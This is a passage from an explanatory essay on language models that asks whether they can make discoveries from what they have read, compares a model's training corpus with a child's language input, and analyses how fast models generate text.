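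Robust use seems the best of the three for deciding whether a model knows a particular fact, as long as we treat it as a matter of degree. A model that answers only after thinking knows the fact less securely than one that answers at once, and one that can only finish the Wikipedia sentence hardly knows it at all. Reliability matters more to the person reading the answer, who sees one reply and can't try four versions of the question. That reader most needs to know how often the model would give an equally fluent answer when it doesn't know.

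## If a model has absorbed so much, can it find what nobody wrote down?

Specialists rarely read one another's work, so a reader who had taken in all of it might notice connections that none of them could. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorised more or less all of human knowledge yet had made no new connection that led to a discovery, and he asked Amodei why. Patel argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice, say, that two things caused the same symptom and that this pointed to a cure.

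Amodei had no full answer, but he agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought the models knew a lot, especially in biology, where discovery depends heavily on knowing many things, but weren't yet skilled enough to combine what they knew. The economist Alex Tabarrok returned to the question in February 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, and reported that Patel had still heard no good answer.

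Patel's question depends on three assumptions: that models hold the corpus, that holding it makes its connections visible, and that no model had discovered anything. The last assumption was reasonable in 2023 but is now false. The other two are harder to judge, and it helps to start with a discovery someone made by reading.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. He had put it together entirely from other people's articles. One group of 34 articles showed that patients tend to have thick blood, platelets that clump easily and vessels that constrict too readily. Another group of 25 showed that eating fish oil thins the blood, makes platelets less sticky and relaxes the vessels.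 The two groups hardly ever cited each other, and Swanson found nobody who had brought them together.

Three years later DiGiacomo and colleagues published a small controlled trial. Among patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease, those taking fish oil could stand the cold for about 47 minutes before an attack, up from 31. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease didn't benefit.

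Swanson called such findings undiscovered public knowledge. One literature links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has linked A to C. But the first two links don't establish the third. Fish oil might have thinned the blood too little to matter, and many other substances affect blood in ways that should help but don't. The literature contains an enormous number of such chains, most of them worthless, so the hard part is picking one that deserves a trial. Swanson later worked with Neil Smalheiser on software that listed candidate chains by finding terms shared by two sets of articles, but people still had to choose which to pursue.

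### Do models have the pieces?

Patel overstated how much models had memorised. As the capacity calculation showed, V4-Pro's weights could hold only a few per cent of its corpus word for word, and models also fail to recall some facts they have stored.

But a Swanson-style discovery depends on facts, not exact wording. Models store findings well when dozens of articles repeat them, as with the effect of fish oil on platelets, but they often lack results that appear only in a single neglected paper. That limits them, because neglected papers are a good place to look for connections that everyone has missed. Still, even the models of 2023 could explain both halves of many arguments like Swanson's, so missing facts can't be the main reason they discovered nothing.

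### Two facts that never meet

Someone who has read both literatures may think of one while reading about the other. A model has no such moment after training, because it computes only when it has text to continue. J Bostock, commenting on *kavya's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writes that a model that has learned "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately can combine them only if both are active in the same computation. Even then it doesn't store the result, so it has to work out "A leads to C" again next time.

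A language model can often answer two questions correctly and still fail to combine the answers. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3 who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year that a given celebrity was born. The model answered 80 per cent of the separate questions (the birth year, and that year's winner) correctly, but only 1.2 per cent of the combined ones. It did much better on some other combinations and got 45.4 per cent right overall. Even when models answered both separate questions correctly, they failed about 40 per cent of the combined ones, and larger models did no better. Much of the gap closed when the model first wrote down the intermediate question and answered it.

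GPT-3 could have seen some of those combinations in its training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans removed that possibility in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024) by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. When the two facts needed for an answer came from separate documents and the model had to answer without writing out the steps, it did no better than chance. It succeeded when the facts had appeared together or when it could write out the steps. In a later version of the study, models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they had already learned.

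Newer models are better at this too. Ryan Greenblatt reported in early 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-step questions about real facts without writing anything first, while GPT-4 answered under 10 per cent.

I would be a mistake to put too much weight on these results, though.

A model that thinks before answering can write out the steps, so it largely avoids the problem. The test questions also name the starting point and the route, whereas nobody told Swanson to start from fish oil or to go by way of blood thickness.

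### Nobody was looking

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern offers that missing starting point as a possible answer to Patel. People keep thinking when they have no task, and an odd pair of ideas sometimes comes to them in the shower or in a dream. A model responds to its prompt and then stops. Its weights are also frozen, so it can't build on yesterday's idea. Gwern compares this to severe amnesia, and knows of no one with that condition who has produced major new work.

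Gwern proposes to fix this with a loop that runs in the background. It draws two stored concepts at random, has one model look for a connection that isn't obvious, and has another model judge the result. Good ideas go back into the store, where they can be combined with others. Because nearly all pairs yield nothing useful, Gwern guesses that the loop could multiply the cost of using a model by up to 20.

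Trying every pair would take far more than that. English Wikipedia has about 7 million articles, which make about 24.5 trillion pairs. If V4-Pro used 1,000 tokens on each pair, it would need about 250 times as much computation as its training took. Having all the texts in one place doesn't reveal the connections between them, because someone or something still has to choose which ones to consider together.

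Ordinary training doesn't help with that choice. In a June 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson pointed out that a model draws on whatever its context makes likely, while a valuable link to a distant field is by nature an unlikely continuation. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the training data matters more than the method of prediction. If developers reward a model for solving problems that need two fields at once, it becomes likely to make such links.

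In 2023 Tabarrok joked that models had probably made discoveries already and "we just haven't asked them", but by 2025 he was less sure. Gwern doubts it too, because tens of millions of people had used chatbots for serious work by then and at least a few discoveries should have turned up. But most of those people were asking for help with their own tasks, and hardly anyone was paying for a model to spend days on an open problem.

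Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that models only fill in the blanks between known facts and that the field was building "yes-men on servers", according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025). He thought a real breakthrough would need a system that doubts its own training data and asks questions nobody expected. Swanson's discovery would count as filling in a blank on this view, so Wolf was asking for more than Patel was.

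### The discoveries of 2026

The evidence began to change at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes how the mathematician Johannes Schmitt got a solution to an open problem from GPT-5. The solution used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Patel conceded to Sanderson that this looked like the kind of discovery he had asked Amodei about, and that he was now "totally moving the goalpost". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

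A result from August is closest to Swanson's. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The points where a certain function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out, and the hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this minimum to 67.2 per cent by combining a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000 with a recent series of papers by other mathematicians. All of that work was in print, but nobody had combined it in this way.

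Anthropic's account also describes how much searching this took. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and for a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner contributed little besides encouragement. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, about as much text as 230 books. Claude also helped write a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

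In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each requiring a particular answer to at least one of three choices. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods had reduced the exponent, but the hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic reports that an internal model found the core of the company's version with no human input. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* notes that both companies' models found the result on 16 October and that both companies checked it in Lean.

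Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers the next day to confirm that every step was valid.

According to Alpöge's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length, Alpöge had Claude combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards the right analogue of that setting. The proof adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That argument relies on multiplicity, or how many times over a function is zero at a point, which is hard to imitate with whole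 numbers. The new proof replaces multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain had to be, along with dozens of other steps that astonished Alpöge.

### How much credit goes to what the models had read?

The systems that made these discoveries differ from the chatbots of 2023 in much more than their training text, so the discoveries don't establish that Patel was right about the models' potential and merely impatient. Their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The systems could also write millions of tokens of working, run programs, divide a problem among many copies and check their results automatically. No published account reports testing whether the discovery would still have happened without one of these ingredients.

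Models in 2023 already had a vast store of facts and discovered nothing of note. In Bojie Li's tests, described earlier, newer open models held no more obscure knowledge than older ones of the same size, although their reasoning had improved steeply. This comparison over time fits Amodei's answer that the models lacked skill. It also counts against the idea that anyone who holds enough text will see the connections in it.

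Still, knowledge surely helped. An agent that had never encountered theta lifts would be unlikely to suggest a chain of them, and few human mathematicians know every field that the Riemann proof draws on. It is unclear how much of this knowledge came from the weights, because such agents can also read papers while they work. Claude's copies downloaded 54 papers during the August work, though only to check that the result was new.

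Some explanations from before 2026 have held up better than others. Gwern was right that finding something new would take a lot of wasted search, as the 650 failed ideas illustrate. But frozen weights were less of an obstacle than he thought, since agents can keep notes in text and build on them. Tabarrok's joke looks better than it did in 2025, because companies got answers once they asked on a large scale. In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted, in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that models would soon go through the literature and settle conjectures by the thousand, and in October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

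Wolf's claim that AI creates no new knowledge is now plainly wrong. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new knowledge even if we describe it as filling in a very large blank, because most of mathematics fits that description. His complaint about questions has held up better, because people had already posed all of these famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis 167 years earlier.

### Giving a model an old library

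A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from before some date and see whether it can reach findings that came later. An ordinary model asked about fish oil and Raynaud's can repeat what Swanson wrote, so its answer doesn't show whether it could have found the link itself. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed stopping the training text at 1911 and seeing whether the model comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

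Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues ran a modest version in 2019, in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They used a much simpler program than a language model. It represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it. It learned from millions of abstracts, for instance, which materials appear in contexts like those of "thermoelectric", the term for materials that turn heat into electricity. The researchers then retrained it on only the abstracts published before various cut-off years. Each time, they listed the 50 materials closest to "thermoelectric" that no abstract had yet linked with it. On average, a listed material was eight times more likely than a randomly chosen one to be studied as a thermoelectric within the next five years.

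So old text can hold usable hints of later research, and a program that can't reason can pick up some of them. But the measure counts what scientists went on to study, and they may have been following the same hints. The measure also doesn't show that the materials were good.

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took abstracts from 2023, altered the result in a copy of each, and asked language models and human experts which version was real. The models were right 81.4 per cent of the time and the experts 63.4 per cent. The researchers checked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. However, recognising a true result from two options is far easier than thinking of one without any options, as Swanson did.

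A shortage of text limits Hassabis's version. The *History LLMs* project, by Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues, trains models on writing from before dates such as 1913. The team collected about 600 billion tokens of dated historical text and trained models with 4 billion weights on 80 billion of those tokens. V4-Pro trained on about 400 times as many tokens as those models. If a model that small failed to find general relativity, that would be weak evidence that the theory was out of reach for someone who had read everything in print by 1911. A success would be much stronger evidence that it was within reach, provided that no later text had slipped into the corpus.

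### Discoveries that take years to check

Nearly all the discoveries of 2026 described here are in mathematics or the theory of computation, where a machine can check an answer. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI's performance on verifiable tasks is pulling further ahead of its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, the Riemann proof is a poor guide to how soon models will make discoveries in fields without a proof checker.

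In the conversation with Sanderson, Patel says he thinks a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a model can attempt it thousands of times from the same starting point. Developers can copy a programming project into hundreds of identical containers, let the model try something different in each, and reward whatever worked. It is just as easy to check whether an online order went through, but a shop's website will block a thousand simultaneous attempts. Starting a business is even harder to repeat, because the market will have changed by the second attempt.

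The medical cure in Patel's original question fails on both counts. A model can propose a thousand treatments in an afternoon, but each one must be tested in the laboratory and then on patients, and researchers can't restart a trial with the same patients in the same condition. The *Robin* project (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) came close to what he described. Its agents searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma. People tested the idea in experiments on cells, and the results supported it. A clinical trial would still have to show whether the drug helps patients, as with fish oil.

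Checking whether a new concept is useful can take longer than a career. Patel's example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, which grew out of Évariste Galois's work on equations around 1830. Niels Henrik Abel had already proved that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula, so Galois would have earned little extra credit for the result under a system that only checked proofs. The academy in Paris rejected his papers, which were hard to follow. Mathematicians took decades to see how useful his way of thinking was, and physicists took longer. A developer who wanted to reward a model for a similar idea would have to wait a century to know whether it deserved the reward.

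## How does what a model reads compare with what a person takes in?

V4-Pro's corpus of 32 trillion tokens is about 24 trillion words. Adults read English at around 250 words a minute, so one person reading nonstop would need about 180,000 years to finish it. At eight hours a day, it would take about 550,000 years, which is longer than our species has existed. Someone who read eight hours a day for 75 years would finish 3.3 billion words, or about one part in 7,300 of the corpus.

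### A lifetime of words

Nobody reads like that, and most of the language people encounter is speech. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, which gives roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. V4-Pro's corpus is 160,000 times larger. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", but a gap that large would require a corpus of 200 trillion tokens.

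The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that a child may hear only 100,000 words a month in a home with little talk, and up to a million in a home with a lot. A keen reader adds about ten million words a year.

| Estimate | Words | How many times larger V4-Pro's corpus is |
|---|---|---|
| Frank, low, by age 20, without reading | 30 million | 800,000 |
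| Patel, by adulthood | 150 million | 160,000 |
| Frank, high, by age 20, with reading | 400 million | 60,000 |

Recordings suggest that these estimates are about right. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Princeton team recorded 15 American homes with infants for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. One child's recordings contained roughly 10 million tokens of speech a year, which at that rate would total 180 million by age 18.

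The corpus is far larger than what a person takes in, but much smaller than everything people have written. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the public text good enough for training amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. V4-Pro's corpus is about a tenth of the central estimate. But that estimate counts repeated use of the same text, which raised it two- to fivefold, so the corpus could be a fifth to a half of the distinct text. The estimate excludes private messages and letters.

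### How much a person keeps

People forget the wording of nearly everything they hear. In 2019 the cognitive scientists Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated how much an adult has to remember to know English. They added up the bits needed to pick out the right sounds, word forms, meanings and grammar from the possible alternatives. The total was about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. Word meanings account for 12 million bits, at about 300 for each of 40,000 words, and grammar for about 700. The estimate for meanings is also the least certain, ranging from half a million to 40 million bits.

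At four bits per token, the rate used earlier for ordinary text, 200 million tokens carry 800 million bits. A person who keeps 12.5 million of those bits retains about 1.6 per cent. V4-Pro's weights can hold at most 4.4 per cent of its corpus.

The two percentages are similar, but they measure different things. The 1.5 megabytes cover a person's knowledge of the language and exclude everything they learned through it, such as the plot of *Hamlet* or the way to the station. The model's figure is an upper limit on everything it could store. The 1.5-megabyte estimate does show that knowing a language takes very little storage. V4-Pro could store 460,000 times as much, so a model's fluency in English is almost no evidence of how much else it has retained.

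### Counting what comes in through the eyes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that counting words misses most of what a child learns from. In talks he has counted bytes instead. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and LeCun assumes each fibre carries one byte a second. That makes about 115 terabytes, close to the 132 terabytes in V4-Pro's corpus. LeCun concludes that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence.

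The result depends heavily on how visual input is converted into bytes or tokens. In an earlier version, LeCun allowed ten bytes per fibre, which put the child about 50 times ahead of the models of the day. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens. At that rate, the 16,000 hours in LeCun's four years of seeing come to 1.7 billion tokens. His figure for the same hours is 115 terabytes, which as ordinary text would be about 29 trillion tokens, or 17,000 times as many.

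Critics object that most of this input is redundant. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes by LeCun's count and learns next to nothing. A fairer measure would be surprise in bits, but nobody has measured it for four years of vision. LeCun replies that a learner needs redundancy, because the predictable part of the input is the part with structure to discover. He is right, since the random strings in the capacity experiments had no redundancy and a model could only memorise them. But his reply also undermines the byte count, because if learning depends on how much structure the input has, 115 terabytes doesn't measure how much there was to learn.

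As Patel points out, a child born blind gets none of LeCun's 115 terabytes of visual data and still learns to talk and reason, so general intelligence can't depend on that data. But blind children hear, touch and move things, and people respond to what they do, so their example doesn't show whether a learner needs some experience besides language.

Patel's other example is weaker. He argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens, but signing is language, and a child in a signing family sees it all day. Deaf children who get little language of any kind in their early years often have lasting trouble with grammar, which suggests that the amount of language matters.

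Attempts to train models on what children see have had mixed results. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* describes a model trained on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. Washington Square News (2024) reports that the model matched words to familiar objects such as apples and cribs, but struggled with knives. A newer test, EgoBabyVLM, uses about 1,000 hours of unedited footage from infants' cameras. According to Yeniçağ's *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor*, models that do well on tidy collections of images did far worse on it. A thousand hours is only about a sixteenth of what the four-year-old in LeCun's example has seen, so we can't tell from these results how well a model would learn from the full amount.

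### Evolution as earlier training

The gap also looks smaller if a baby doesn't start from nothing. On this view, evolution did the equivalent of pre-training over hundreds of millions of years, and childhood only finishes the training.

Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold anything like the facts in a large model. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can carry at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is equivalent to one byte per letter.) V4-Pro's weights take up about a thousand times that maximum, and the genome also has to specify organs such as the liver.

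This argument is evidence against inheriting facts on a large scale, but not against inherited knowledge in general. Mollica and Piantadosi's 1.5 megabytes would fit into the genome 500 times over. The reason to think babies aren't born knowing English words is that they learn whatever language they grow up with.

Genes could still supply something more general. Frank mentions inborn knowledge of objects, agents and events, and constraints on how the brain learns. Patel accepts that evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning. These can be compact, just as the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the weights it produces. A better program can greatly reduce the data the model needs.

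Evolution may well explain why children need so little language, but that isn't a reason to add our ancestors' experience to a child's total. Natural selection kept the gene variants of those who had more surviving children, and almost everything those ancestors saw and heard was lost.

### Training models on a child's share

A more direct approach is to train models on about as much language as a child hears. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. By Frank's higher figure, a child hears 100 million words by about the age of eight. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced a further division for English, Dutch and Chinese.

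The organisers now limit repetition too. In the main division, a model can process up to a billion words in total, or ten passes through the full 100 million words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that children may replay some memories but hardly relive the same input hundreds of times.

The 2025 results varied widely by task. One test measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". Some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had trained on trillions of tokens. On GLUE, a set of tests that includes reading comprehension and drawing inferences, the entries scored below both Llama and people, even after extra training on examples of each task. They were also much worse than children at picking up what a speaker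 implies.

The models also could not reliably learn a task from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which this ability's underlying mechanism developed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is more than ten times what Patel's adult has encountered, yet children learn the rules of a new board game in minutes.

The competition also gives some evidence on why children do better. Frank suggests that inborn knowledge, the senses and conversation with adults might all help. In 2025 the only entry to train on pictures as well as text scored below the organisers' own models. Entrants could also let a larger model correct or mark their model's writing, but this worked less well than training on ordinary text. Pictures and a larger model's feedback are crude substitutes for a child's senses and conversations with adults, so these results are only weak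 evidence against Frank's suggestions.

The approaches that did best changed the model's design or what it had to predict. Arranging texts from easy to hard, as a school would, was the most popular idea but helped less. No entry in the main division beat the previous year's winner overall. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best score posted for English grammar in the multilingual division in 2026 was 80.75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

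### One model for each child

The Princeton team went further and trained a separate model for each of eight children on the speech from that child's home, day by day and in the original order. *Science* published the study in November 2026, as Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) reported in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*. According to the preprint, *The Richness of Experience* by Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), one part of each model learned to sort sound into 512 kinds of unit, each lasting 20 milliseconds, and another part learned to predict the next unit. Neither part started with any knowledge of English.

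After 12 to 15 months of simulated time, the models could tell apart 36 to 38 of the 39 English speech sounds. Models with long enough recordings later learned thousands of words. Parents filled in a checklist of 649 common words every month, and the researchers used it to compare the models with the children. On average, the models reached each stage within 22 days of the children.

The models had a good deal of help in reaching the halfway mark at the right age. The researchers used each child's own vocabulary curve to adjust how much speech the model replayed, how often it updated its weights and when its word learning took off. The measures of word learning also differed. Parents reported which words a child understood, whereas the researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sound 15 times, even though the model had no meaning to attach to it. The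 models' input was also computer-generated speech made from transcripts, without background noise such as a television or a crying sibling.

The study still shows that a fairly general learner can find English sounds and word forms in one household's speech. But the model for a child the researchers call Coral had to process about 25 to 30 times as much speech each day as the child heard, most of it replayed from recent days. With five or fewer rounds of training, it struggled to learn words. Raviv and colleagues compare the replay to how the sleeping brain seems to revisit the day.

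When the researchers gave Coral's model only a tenth of the speech, it learned none of the 649 words in two years. A tenth is about a million tokens a year, close to Frank's estimate for the children who hear least, and those children do learn to talk. Other settings might have helped the model, but this evidence suggests that a child needs less speech than the model does, even to learn the sounds of words.

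### Has learning become more efficient?

Patel argues from this gap that AI has improved mainly because developers have added more and better data. He thinks sample efficiency, which he calls one definition of intelligence, may have barely improved in recent years.

The factor of 160,000 doesn't measure sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill, because much of V4-Pro's corpus went towards breadth that no person has. Nobody who has taken in 200 million tokens can discuss organic chemistry in Korean, translate a Danish contract and fix a program in any of twenty programming languages. BabyLM is fairer because it compares particular skills, and the gap it shows seems small for grammar and large for understanding.

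Patel's best evidence comes from training after pre-training. Companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a model to have, even polishing Word documents. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. Patel argues that an inherited head start can't explain this difference, because pre-training has already given the model the equivalent of an education, and an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

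He also points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. He reasons that data must matter more than training tricks, because rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy tricks that way. This evidence is weaker because methods also spread, through published papers and staff who change jobs. DeepSeek, for example, described V4-Pro's design in detail.

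Could larger models close the gap? The brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, and larger models do learn more from each token. Patel's reply uses a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 while developing their model Chinchilla:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. When developers divide a computing budget optimally between weights and data, the weights term is about 0.82 times the data term. With infinitely many weights, the weights term would vanish, and the data term could grow to 1.82 times its original size without raising the loss. Developers could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Either factor is tiny compared with a gap of many thousands.

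The formula describes only one way of training, though, and better methods can beat it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a model could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a person. They trained on the text repeatedly, penalised large weights much more heavily than usual, and combined the predictions of several models. The result matched what a standard method would achieve with about five times as much data. Researchers can therefore improve sample efficiency, but they have rarely tried to, because until recently fresh text was easier to get than extra computation.

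The better-known estimates of algorithmic progress measure savings in computation rather than data. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given level of language modelling performance had halved about every eight months. Methods that save computation don't necessarily save data, and can even need more of it. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher on the same computing budget, with a quarter of the weights and more than four times as much text.

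Patel's claim therefore holds up fairly well for what goes into the weights, but it is much less convincing for what a model can learn from its context window. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, though it did worse in the other direction. The material was around 250,000 tokens, roughly what Patel's adult takes in over a week or two.

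Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models got nearly all of the benefit from the example sentences in such a book, rather than from its explanations of grammar. The model also needed its trillions of tokens of pre-training before it could learn anything this way, as the BabyLM results suggest. It can no longer use what it learned of Kalamang once the book is out of its context window, while the person who studied the book may remember some of the language for years.

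## Does a model think faster than a person?

A language model's speed can mean four things. Clock rate is the number of basic steps a chip takes each second, usually more than a billion. Generation speed is the number of tokens that appear each second in a single reply. Throughput is the number of tokens a machine produces each second for all its users together. A data centre can produce a million tokens a second while each user's reply appears at 50 tokens a second. Completion time is how long someone waits for a usable result.

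### Transistors and neurons

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare transistors, the switches in a computer chip, with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even an unusually fast neuron fires about a hundred times. At one billion switches a second, the transistor is about ten million times faster. They allow 1,000 chip operations for each firing of a neuron, which reduces the advantage to a factor of 10,000. They conclude that a machine could run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a brain.

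The researcher Ege Erdil had already objected to comparisons of this kind in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). A 1-gigahertz chip ticks once a nanosecond, but a nanosecond is too short for any useful part of a model's work. On Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip, reading a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. The basic operation in a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines a list of numbers with a grid of weights. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, or more than 6,000 ticks.

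Erdil then estimates how fast a model can write:

1. A chip is only busy enough to be economical when the multiplications are large, and a large one takes at least 100 microseconds.
2. A typical model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications each. Each multiplication needs the result of the one before, so all 200 have to run in sequence.
3. At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds.
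4. The model can't start on the next token until it has this one, so it writes at most 50 tokens a second.

The same chip can work on many other users' tokens during those 20 milliseconds. That raises throughput, but nobody's reply arrives sooner.

Different hardware could get much closer to the clock rate. Ordinary chips share a limited number of arithmetic units among billions of weights, while each connection in a brain does its own work. In the comments on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips calculated that giving each of 175 billion weights its own unit would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one Nvidia H100 chip, and thought such a machine could run about a million times faster than a brain. Another commenter replied that a version with 10¹⁵ units would cover about two square kilometres, and that even light can't cross a kilometre more than 300,000 times a second.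 The engineer proposed linking thousands of small chips with optical cables, but signals would still take time to travel between them.

The figure of 10,000 is therefore an estimate of what someone might build. It can't tell us how fast any existing model is.

### How fast models write

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second is still close to the speed of the best models. At the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed GPT-6 Astra at 79 tokens a second, Gemini 4 Carbon at 83 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 97, all at high thinking settings.

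Specialised hardware is much faster. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports that Amazon's coding model Ergo reaches up to 2,200 tokens a second on a system the company released in preview in December. The start-up Taalas has built the weights of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, into a chip's circuits. It says the chip generates over 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. At that speed, a token takes about 59 microseconds, less than Erdil allowed for one multiplication.

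Erdil's limit of 100 microseconds comes from using the hardware economically, not from physics. An operator who accepts a lot of idle capacity can split each multiplication among many chips. At the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. Models can also have fewer layers than he assumed. V4-Pro has 61 and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. A small model can draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, so a pass can yield more than one token. The layers still have to run one after another in each pass.

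Fast models are often less capable. K2 Horizon generates 681 tokens a second but scored 18 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59. GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that it reaches up to 750 tokens a second with no loss of quality on chips made by Cerebras, Er's employer. That is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a speed of about 12,000 tokens a second for a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights on hardwired chips, but that figure comes from a simulation.

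Gwern argued in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025) that no law of nature ties the speed of a model to the speed of human thought. A 70-billion-weight model had completed a programming task in 1.5 seconds, and he guessed that a combination of improvements could cut this to about 10 milliseconds. He suggested merging layers, shortening the model's working notes, running chips faster with better cooling, designing a programming language that needs fewer tokens, and building a model's weights into a chip, as Taalas has since done. Nobody has combined these improvements, and each might reduce the quality of the output, so his estimate is still a guess. But the spread from 79 to 17,000 tokens a second supports his main point.

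### Why models read faster than they write

A model takes in a prompt much faster than it writes a reply, because the whole prompt is available from the start. Each layer can process all the prompt's tokens at once, using the results of the layer before. When the model writes, it has to run each token through every layer before it can produce the next one.

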